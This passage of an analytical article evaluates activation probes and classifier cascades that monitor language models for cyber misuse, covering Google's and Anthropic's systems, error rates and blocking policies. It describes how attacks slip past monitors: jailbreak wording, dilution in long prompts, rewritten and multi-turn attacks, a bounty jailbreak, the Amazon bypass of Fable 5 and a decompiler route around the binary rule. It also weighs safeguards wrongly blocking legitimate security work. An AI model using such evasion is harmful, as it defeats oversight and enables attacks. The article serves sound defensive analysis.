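The selected probe missed 8.58% of the short attacks in plain form but only 2.41% of the same attacks with jailbreaks applied. A likely reason is that the wording of published jailbreaks is itself suspicious. The added text also gives a probe that takes a maximum more chances to cross the threshold. It had the opposite effect on the mean-pooled linear probe, which missed 70.48% of the jailbroken attacks, presumably because the extra text diluted the signal.

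The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks, which are a better guide to what a determined user could do. The researchers call this set "adaptive" red teaming, although the final attacker does not adapt. An earlier version made up to ten attempts at each request and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. In tests on 100 requests, this did worse than repeating the first attempt, so the researchers settled for a single rewrite per attack.

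A miss rate for single attempts understates the danger from someone who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 25% chance of getting past the monitor and producing a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 ≈ 94%

Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

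### Attacks inside long prompts

Dilution harmed detection most on long prompts. Of three probes trained only on short texts, the selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks, the mean-pooled linear probe 99.13% and the standard attention probe 87.88%. On short attacks, the linear probe missed 13.69% and the attention probe 9.98%, so both could usually recognise such requests when they were not surrounded by a lot of code.

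The linear probe with a moving average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 13.55% of the long benign prompts, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models tested, also did poorly, missing 55.41% of the long attacks.

The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their underlying requests also appeared in the short training data. That makes the 3.03% more credible as a result for new requests. But it covers only one artificial kind of prompt, a single request attached to public code and padded almost to the maximum length. A real attacker might paste in 50,000 tokens of server logs or spread the request over several files. The study also combines all three positions of the harmful request into one rate, so the average could hide a weakness at one of them.

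### Comparison with language models as classifiers

The researchers used Gemini as a classifier by putting each prompt after a fixed set of instructions and asking the model to judge it. They also tried eight other sets of instructions. Some caught more attacks and some raised fewer false alarms, but none beat the original on both. They ran Gemini Pro with its smallest reasoning allowance, 128 tokens, so it might have done better with more.

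Neither the selected probe nor Flash was better on every type of request. They missed the same share of short attacks. Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks, and it was less likely to flag ordinary requests. The probe flagged about half as many hard negatives, and did better on long attacks and known jailbreaks. Pro flagged the same share of short hard negatives as the probe but missed nearly twice as many short attacks. This is an impressive result for the probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

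The study also combines the nine rates into a single test error for each classifier, reporting 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. These totals need more caution because they are supposed to use the same weights as the threshold rule, but applying those weights to the printed error rates gives 4.2%, 3.1% and 4.2%.

All 16 printed totals fit, to within rounding, if each of the five miss rates has a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. Similarly, the stated weight for misses in the earlier weighting is 1, but the printed totals fit a weight of 0.4. In both cases the weight that fits is two-fifths of the stated one, as it would be if the five attack sets together counted as two. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain this.

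The discrepancy does not affect the individual error rates, but it changes some rankings. The printed totals, which use the earlier weighting, put the selected probe (0.88%) ahead of Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%). Recalculating the totals with the stated weights puts Pro first (1.44%), followed by Flash (1.60%) and the probe (1.65%).

Flash and Pro both beat every probe in the printed totals, yet the text also claims that a close relative of the selected probe "outperforms all LLMs". That probe uses the highest single-token score instead of a window average. With the stated weights, it would beat Pro (3.6% against 4.2%) but still trail Flash. The best probes seem to come close to Flash and Pro, with the order depending on how much weight each kind of error gets.

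A developer can also summarise a probe's performance in a single number, the share of attacks it catches at a chosen false positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats this as a key measure because a company can reasonably stop or double-check only a small part of its benign traffic. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false positives but found them confusing because the results jumped abruptly when a probe crossed the limit.

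### Small samples, label noise and other limits

Some of the rates are based on very few prompts. The study does not list how many hard negatives it tested, but the printed percentages fit totals of 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. The selected probe's 6.71% would then be 10 false alarms out of 149 (95% confidence interval about 4% to 12%, by standard methods), and its 11.48% would be 7 out of 61 (about 6% to 22%). On the multi-turn set, the probe and Pro would differ by one conversation.

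The attack sets also seem smaller than the study's appendix suggests. The appendix lists 918 short attacks and 1,718 long ones in the test split, but the study's percentages fit totals of 431 and 231. Filtering explains only part of the gap for the long attacks, because the appendix lists 436 of them after filtering.

The published error bars for the probes estimate how much a probe's test error would change if the team repeated its selection from 100 random starting points. They leave out the uncertainty that comes from the size of the test set, so a probe's true uncertainty is larger than the figure shows. The error bars for the language models reflect only the size of the test set, because the team ran each model once with no randomness.

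In the team's resampling tests, the selected design beat both linear probes every time and the standard attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. The best designs were nearly tied. The selected probe beat the one from AlphaEvolve, the automated search, in 51% of comparisons, and the variant that takes the highest single token in 48%. That variant had a lower test error, but the researchers preferred the selected probe because its error bars were much narrower. They chose it after seeing the test results, so it may look slightly better than it would on fresh data.

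Random starting values affect a probe's error, but less than its design does. Training 100 copies from different starting values and keeping the one that did best on validation lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, whereas the best design's error was about 4 points lower than the mean-pooled linear probe's. The copy that did best on validation was often much worse than the copy that did best on the test set, so a validation set closer to real traffic might help select a better copy without any change to the design.

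Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled prompts account for some of the errors, but they don't estimate how many. If the selected probe missed 37 of 431 short attacks and 10 of those 37 were in fact harmless, its miss rate would be 6.4% instead of 8.6%. Mislabelling can also hide mistakes, because a probe trained on similar labels may repeat the experts' errors and be scored as correct. The study doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so we can't tell how accurate a perfect probe would appear.

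Nobody outside Google can rerun the main tests, since they require Gemini's activations. The researchers repeated parts of the work on Gemma 2 9B, an open model, using public datasets about news topics, ethics and truthfulness. The ordinary attention probe was among the best on these datasets, where the training and test texts came from the same sources. This result supports the view that distribution shift caused the probe's failure on long cyber prompts, but it adds no evidence about cyber misuse.

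### Later tests on other kinds of misuse

Studies published since January 2026 have mostly tested probes on mixed collections of harmful prompts, and none seems to give separate error rates for cyber requests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines how typing errors affect several kinds of probe, including the attention and MultiMax designs, on 29 datasets that range from malicious emails to general jailbreaks. Such studies cannot be used to check Google's figures, but they show how easily a probe's error rates change with the data.

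Thresholds in particular transfer poorly to other kinds of prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that it blocked about 1% of a general collection of instructions. The same threshold blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. The probe was good at telling harmful prompts from benign ones and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences. Google's 0.7% comes from coding requests on a single product, so it may not hold for customers who use Gemini differently, especially security companies.

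More and better hard negatives could help those customers. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page. Standard probes wrongly flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. When the researchers added matched harmless examples to the training data and changed nothing else, this rate fell to between 3% and 16% across six open models. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes also caught slightly more of the successful attacks than before. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught varied by model.

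The improvement was possible because the original probes had relied on clues that had little to do with injections. In the standard evaluation, a classifier given only the length of the texts and their position in the conversation ranked an attack above a harmless text at least 91% of the time. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly argues that probes for malicious prompts in general pick up trigger words and the phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness. That study mainly used the last token's activation in the last layer, which is a poor basis for a probe, so the problem may be less severe for designs like Google's. But a cyber probe could still learn to treat words such as "exploit" and "payload" as signs of an attack, even though defenders use them constantly.

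For attacks spread over several turns, it may help to measure how a conversation changes. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares the current activation with the one at the start:

drift(t) = [h(t) − h(0)] · u

Here h(t) and h(0) are the activations at step t and at the start, and u is a fixed direction that separates safe from unsafe conversations. This score almost perfectly detected harmful goals that users had split into innocent-looking requests. It did poorly on tasks that were openly harmful from the first message, since there was little change to detect. Google's selected probe has the opposite weakness, missing about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, so the two methods might work well together. Nobody appears to have tried the combination on cyber requests.

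## How flagged requests are checked a second time

When attacks are rare, even a good probe is wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a probe catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of benign ones. In 10,000 requests, it flags an average of 0.9 malicious ones and 50 benign ones. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are malicious, is 0.9 / 50.9, or just under 2%. A developer who blocked every flagged request would block more than 50 harmless requests for each attack stopped.

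A second classifier can sort the flags before anyone acts on them. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 0.81 malicious requests and 2.5 benign ones remain, and precision rises to about 24%. But the system now catches 81% of attacks instead of 90%, because the second classifier discards some true flags and cannot recover attacks that the probe missed.

### How the base rate limits precision

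The same calculation is shorter in odds. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is malicious, and each stage multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two flag rates:

odds that a flagged request is malicious = base-rate odds × (share of attacks flagged / share of benign requests flagged)

The ratio is 0.9 / 0.005 = 180 for the probe and 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 for the second stage, so 3,240 for the two together. With base-rate odds of 1 to 9,999, the final odds are about 0.32 to 1, which is the 24% from before. The same two classifiers give very different precision at other base rates:

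| Base rate | Precision after the probe | Precision after both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

Kramár and colleagues describe attacks as very rare but give no number, so readers can't calculate their probe's precision from the published error rates. If 1 in 10,000 requests were an attack, their selected probe would have a precision of about 1.3% on short prompts, slightly worse than the invented probe's.

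Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two stages make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language-model tools for penetration testing, shows that a second stage helps less as the two stages share more errors, and eventually not at all. Suppose the second stage repeats the probe's mistake on half of the false flags and judges the other half as before. The share of false flags it keeps then rises from 5% to 52.5%, and precision falls from 24% to 3%. By this reasoning, running two different prompts on one model adds delay but works no better than a single detector.

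Shared errors are a particular worry for cyber requests because the benign requests that a probe flags mostly look like attacks, and may well fool the second classifier too. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more likely to flag hard negatives than ordinary coding requests. A classifier's false positive rate on general traffic is therefore a poor guide to how many of the probe's false alarms it will clear.

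### Clear, escalate or flag

An arrangement in which a cheap classifier sends only some cases to a more expensive one is called a cascade. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds on the probe's score:

1. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system clears the text and does nothing more.
2. If the score falls between the thresholds, the system escalates the text to a language model, whose verdict is final.
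3. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the text without consulting the language model.

With thresholds of −1 and +6, for instance, a recipe question that scores −5 never reaches the language model. The administrator's request for a working exploit might score +2 and go to the language model for a second check. A request for ransomware with a ransom note might score +8, and the system would flag it immediately.

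The third step needs a very high threshold. If 1 in 10,000 texts is malicious, an attack must be about 10,000 times as likely as a benign text to exceed the upper threshold for half of the directly flagged texts to be malicious. If 30% of attacks score that high, no more than 0.003% of benign texts can. The study's appendix lists 33,132 short benign prompts for testing, and 0.003% of that is about one prompt, so the test set is barely large enough to show whether the threshold is high enough.

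Requests that the probe clears never reach the second stage, so any attacks among them go undetected. Flash was better than the probe at catching rewritten attacks, but this helps a cascade only when the probe still scores the rewritten attack above the lower threshold.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that escalates everything and calculate how much error each saved call to the language model would add. They sort the texts by probe score. For the k lowest-scoring texts, the added error from clearing them directly is:

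L(k) = sum over those k texts of (loss if cleared − loss if escalated)

Clearing the a lowest-scoring texts and flagging the b highest-scoring texts directly saves a + b calls to the language model. Clearing adds L(a) to the error and flagging adds R(b), and the total is L(a) + R(b) because the decisions at the two ends don't affect each other. The procedure keeps extending whichever end adds the least error per saved call. Either L or R can be negative, since the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong, and in that case saving the call also improves accuracy.

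Kramár and colleagues show that the lowest-error cascade never requires switching at random between two pairs of thresholds to match a developer's fixed budget exactly. They also warn against such switching, because an attacker could resubmit the same request until it happened to get through.

### Two studies from 2025

Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected most of the candidates. Two studies in 2025 used activation probes as the first layer.

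In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades on prompts about biological weapons. The cost per harmless prompt follows a simple formula, where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on:

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

Because the probe uses almost no compute, the total depends almost entirely on f, the fraction of requests passed to the classifier. Putting a probe with a moving average in front of the largest classifier cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the probe screened out prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

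The researchers did not test attacks aimed at the probe. They warned that a small weakness in the first stage could matter a great deal if attackers find that stage easier to fool than the second. They suggested improving the system by sorting prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure, as Google's cascade later did, and by combining the scores of both stages, which became part of Anthropic's next system.

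McKenzie and colleagues used cascades because their probes were too weak to work alone. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They concluded that neither should directly trigger actions that affect users, but that a much higher false positive rate is acceptable if a false alarm only leads to further analysis. In one comparison, a cascade that ran a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain performed as well as running that model on every case. No cascade beat their strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, though some performed nearly as well with far less computation.

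Their way of picking uncertain cases would not suit misuse monitoring. It escalates the texts whose scores are closest to the median, which works on their test sets because half of the texts are high-stakes. If 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, the median request is an ordinary harmless one, so the second stage would check harmless requests instead of uncertain ones.

### Google's cascade for cyber requests

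The lowest-error cascade in Kramár and colleagues' study combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and sent about 8% of cases to Flash. It cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Its test error was lower than Flash's 2.04% and the probe's 2.64%, although the researchers give the cascade's own error only in a chart. (These totals have the weighting problem described in the previous section.)

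The reported cost, one-fiftieth of running Flash on every text, is hard to reconcile with escalating 8% of cases. If the texts were equally long, escalating 8% of them would cost about 8% as much as running Flash on all of them, not 2%. An appendix gives the share escalated at the same settings as about 3%, which matches neither figure. The escalated texts may have been shorter than average, which would reduce their share of the cost, but the researchers don't say so. All of these shares describe the study's data, which contain far more attacks than live traffic does.

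The improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the order in which they rank. They calculate the cascade's interval from an approximation, with f for the share escalated:

cascade error ≈ (1 − f) × probe error + f × language model error

With f at 8%, the formula gives 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone and contradicts the reported result. The formula treats the escalated texts as a random sample, but a cascade helps because it escalates the texts that the probe is likely to get wrong. The choice of thresholds may also make the cascade look better than it is. The researchers say in one place that they set the thresholds on validation data, and in another that they tried a range of them on the test data.

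The cost saving is much better supported. Even if the cascade is only as accurate as Flash and the less favourable cost estimate is right, it costs about a twelfth as much as Flash. Spending more to escalate a larger share of texts eventually raised the error, and Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget.

The probe and Flash often made different mistakes in the tests, even though the probe reads Flash's activations. Flash raised more false alarms on hard negatives but caught more multi-turn attacks. Training the probe on labelled examples apparently gave it a different standard from the one Flash applies when following written instructions.

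### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published results from a cascade running on live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested it only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They compared four systems. The oldest uses separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and its successor uses one "exchange" classifier that checks both together. The third is a cascade of two text classifiers, and the fourth is the same cascade with a linear probe in place of the first classifier.

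| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk attacks found / attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage is a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This cascade has no upper threshold, so the probe cannot block anything without the second stage. For escalated exchanges, the system combines both scores:

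final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score carries slightly more than half of the weight in the final score. If the probe scores an exchange +2 and the classifier scores it −4, the final score is −0.7. If the probe's score is +5 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is +1.85, and a threshold of 0 would flag the exchange despite the classifier's negative score.

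Combining the scores makes sense only if the stages make different mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, an earlier version of the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small text classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for these averages on the same data they used to measure the results, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

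The new system needs about 8 times less computation than the cascade of two text classifiers and about 40 times less than the exchange classifier. The eightfold saving follows from the published figures. In the older cascade, the first stage ran on all traffic, used a third as much computation per check as the second stage, and escalated about 10%, so the average was 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage check. The probe uses almost no computation and escalates 5.5%, so the average is 0.055. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

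The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. Anthropic's summary calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries and a drop of 87% from the original classifiers. The first claim is generous because the 0.05% is a share of all queries, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged ones were harmful. The second is generous because the drop is measured from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025, while their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the new one, although the rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences mean little.

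To test the system's resistance to jailbreaks, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk attack, meaning it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attack took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

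One success is too few to show that the new system is stronger than the others. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside it later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks during development, regardless of how good the classifiers were.

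These figures may not hold for cyber misuse, because security professionals ask about exploits every day, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent. Even in Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A cyber probe would probably have to escalate more than 5.5% of a security company's traffic, and the second stage could not safely clear 99% of the escalated requests. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Claude Opus 5 uses the same architecture for cyber misuse, with a probe that escalates flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

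### What happens after a flag

The precision a developer needs depends on what the flag triggers. Logging is the mildest response, because a false alarm only adds an entry to a record and doesn't affect the user. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor cyber use without blocking it, since only vetted partners had access to the model. For a service open to the public, logging alone is weak protection because the attacker gets the answer before the developer finds out.

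Human review can serve as a third stage, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest funding it with the money saved by probes. Reviewers' time limits how many flags they can check. In the invented example, the probe alone flags about 5,090 of a million requests, and 331 remain flagged after the second stage. At five minutes each, review would take 424 hours without the second stage and 28 hours with it. Review is also too slow to stop an answer the model is already writing, so it mainly helps with decisions about accounts and with finding mistakes in the classifiers.

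Stopping the answer prevents the harm directly if the system acts before the useful part appears. But every false alarm denies a user an answer, possibly during urgent defensive work. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its classifiers will still block some benign and borderline uses, though with fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. An attacker who is blocked also knows to try different wording.

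The system can instead pass the request to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place and the user is told about the switch. A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says such switches happen about 5% of the time and defends them on the grounds that the realistic alternative was to have Opus all of the time. That argument is strongest when the danger comes from the better model's additional capabilities. If the weaker model can also write the exploit, switching provides no protection unless that model has its own safeguards.

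Suspending an account is the hardest response to justify from flags alone. With a precision of 24%, about three out of four suspensions based on a single flag would be of innocent users. Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they send more requests. After both stages, the invented system wrongly flags 0.025% of benign requests. If the errors were independent, someone who sends 50 benign requests on each of 250 working days would have a 96% chance of at least one false flag in a year.

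## The cyber probes developers have put into use

In February 2026, Anthropic used cyber probes to alert its own staff to possible misuse. By June, a cyber probe was part of a system that cut off answers on a publicly available model. Almost all the published evidence on how well this works comes through Anthropic, including most of the results from outside testers.

### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Carlini and colleagues presented the new probes as a tool for the company's Safeguards team, which finds and responds to misuse. They wrote that the company might start blocking traffic in real time, and warned that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) repeated this warning. Carlini and colleagues gave no error rates, so security professionals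 couldn't judge how much friction to expect.

Cyber Security News reports six new probes, while Carlini and colleagues mention new probes without saying how many. Running several takes little extra compute because they can all use the same activations, and each can detect a different harm. But each added probe can also increase the total number of false alarms. If each of six probes wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign requests and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag about 3%.

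### Google and OpenAI

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The statement does not specify which versions these are, which kinds of misuse the probes cover, or whether flagged content is blocked. The deployed probes may perform better or worse than those in the study.

OpenAI's announcement of its trusted-access programme describes automated, classifier-based monitors that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity. These could equally be probes or text classifiers.

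### Three categories of misuse

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers with little human help. The company kept it from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists three categories of misuse that its probes monitored:

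- Prohibited use, where Anthropic expects benign cases to be very rare. Its example is developing computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves.
- High-risk dual use, where some uses are benign but an attacker could do significant harm. The example is exploit development.
- Dual use, where benign use is frequent but harm is possible. The example is vulnerability detection.

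These categories sort requests by technique, and each comes with an estimate of how often people use the technique innocently. That share limits a probe's precision, however well it detects the technique. Suppose a probe detects requests for worms and exploits perfectly. If 95% of the people asking for worms are malicious but only 20% of those asking for exploits are, then 5% of its worm flags and 80% of its exploit flags fall on legitimate users.

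Anthropic did not block Mythos Preview's users when a probe flagged them, because it wanted trusted defenders to use the model's full abilities. The partners had joined the programme to find flaws in important software and prove they were real, which is work in the second and third categories. Instead of blocking this work, Anthropic had checked the partners before giving them access. The probes could still help if someone stole a partner's account or an employee misused it.

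Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses of future public models with strong cyber abilities and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual use.

### The first blocks and the complaints

Anthropic put this plan into practice with Claude Opus 4.7, whose safeguards automatically block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk cyber use. The company also tried during training to make the model less capable of offensive work than Mythos Preview. Security professionals' requests that had worked on Opus 4.6 could now fail. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because it judged Sonnet 5 much weaker at cyber tasks than the newest Mythos model.

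Complaints about refusals can show which kinds of work the safeguards disrupt, but calculating an error rate also requires the total number of benign requests. Suppose 300 people each report that Anthropic wrongly blocked a request. The error rate based on those reports would be 0.03% if users had sent a million benign security requests in total, but 3% if they had sent 10,000. Many blocked users probably reword the request and never report it, so the true number of wrongful blocks could be much higher.

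Complaints also mix classifier errors with blocks that Anthropic may have intended. A developer blocked while fixing a known bug has run into a classifier error. Anthropic may have meant to block a penetration tester, even one with a signed contract, because it treats penetration testing as high-risk dual use. A more accurate classifier would help the developer but not the penetration tester.

### Fable 5's two stages

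On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both, Fable 5's cyber safeguards are a cascade modelled on *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language-model classifier is the second stage. The fallback to an Opus model is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but not by default in its developer API.

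Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on exchanges that broke its rules, then altered these examples to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It repeatedly added new attacks written by automated red-teamers. It also gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it believes they make widespread abuse possible. Google, by comparison, had very few multi-turn attacks for training its research probes.

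Anthropic gives one clear detection rate for the system, which comes from ExploitBench. In this test, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model made five attempts at each flaw in each of two set-ups, for a total of 410 attempts of up to 300 turns each. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, or 99.3%. The second stage sees only what the probe passes on, so the probe must have flagged at least those 407.

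This is good evidence that the probe recognises sustained exploit development when nobody tries to hide it. But the test was easy in that every attempt involved the same program and the safeguards had many chances to flag each one. They did so after 27 turns on average, and a user who asks for a short exploit in one message would give them far fewer chances. The average also doesn't show how much useful work the model had done by turn 27, and an attacker would keep that work.

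The UK AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants and other outside testers also tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concludes from these tests and its own that the safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

ExploitBench can't measure false positives, because every attempt in it is an attack. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside study, tries to measure them by giving Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic subjects. It counts how many the classifier refuses and uses Opus 4.8 as a control. This is more reliable than counting complaints because the total number of harmless questions is known. However, exam questions are a poor substitute for security work, and Fable 5 also has biology and chemistry classifiers that could cause some of the refusals. Any measured rate may also go out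 of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

### A bypass and its repair

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

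Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the bypass. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. It concludes that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocks as part of its safety margin. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion because its model was off the market, but the comparison is sensible. An attacker gains little by jailbreaking Fable 5 for something that Haiku 4.5 will do. Opus 4.8 could also write the demonstration, so the fallback to Opus would not by itself have kept it from being written.

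Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is weak evidence about the next bypass, because a developer should be able to reach a high rate on a technique it has trained against. The company says the new classifier also flags more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. The classifier could have caught the technique partly by flagging more of everything similar. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

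### Four categories instead of three

With Fable 5 back in use, Anthropic published a more detailed policy with four categories. The table gives some of its examples.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, evading antivirus software, servers that control malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escaping from a virtual machine, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better controls on who gets access |
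| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

The cyber classifiers are not meant to detect fraud without malware, cheating in games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although other classifiers cover some activities of this kind. Failing to flag a scam email is therefore not an error by the cyber probe.

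The main change is to vulnerability detection, which Anthropic had treated as a single dual-use activity in April. Its classification now depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This is a sensible measure of how much Fable 5 adds to an attacker's abilities, but it is awkward to teach to a classifier because a request to search code for bugs doesn't show how well hidden they are. Activations from the response may be more informative, once the model has started to work out the flaw.

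The correct label for a request also changes over time. Anthropic's scheme for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. Tricking a model into finding it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would count as serious. Doing so today would not count at all, because every scanner detects it. A probe trained on last year's labels would keep flagging searches that have since become harmless by this standard, until Anthropic relabelled the examples and retrained it.

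### Source code and compiled binaries

Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 confirms NeuralTrust's report that the model has a two-stage design like Fable 5's. The safeguards aim to block the same things as Fable 5's, except that Opus 5 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled binaries.

Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Companies often sell software only as binaries. Anthropic reasons that developers need to find bugs in their own source code, while people who search binaries for bugs are more often attackers without access to the source. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary.

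This rule is much easier for a classifier to apply than judging who the user is. Source code and machine instructions look very different, and the model has to process whichever one the user supplies, so its activations very probably reflect the difference. But the rule may not separate attackers from defenders well. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, including an intruder looking for a way into the many systems that run it. All three flaws that Carlini and colleagues described in February were in open-source programs. A defender, such as a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought, may have only the binary.

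A user could also get round the rule with a decompiler, which turns a binary back into something close to source code. They could then paste in the result and call it their own project. To prevent this, the classifier would have to recognise decompiled code or the suspicious steps that led to it.

Anthropic's case for the exception rests partly on Opus 5 being much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Its tests, which it ran with the safeguards off, give that some support:

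| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open-source targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox 147 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits in ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |

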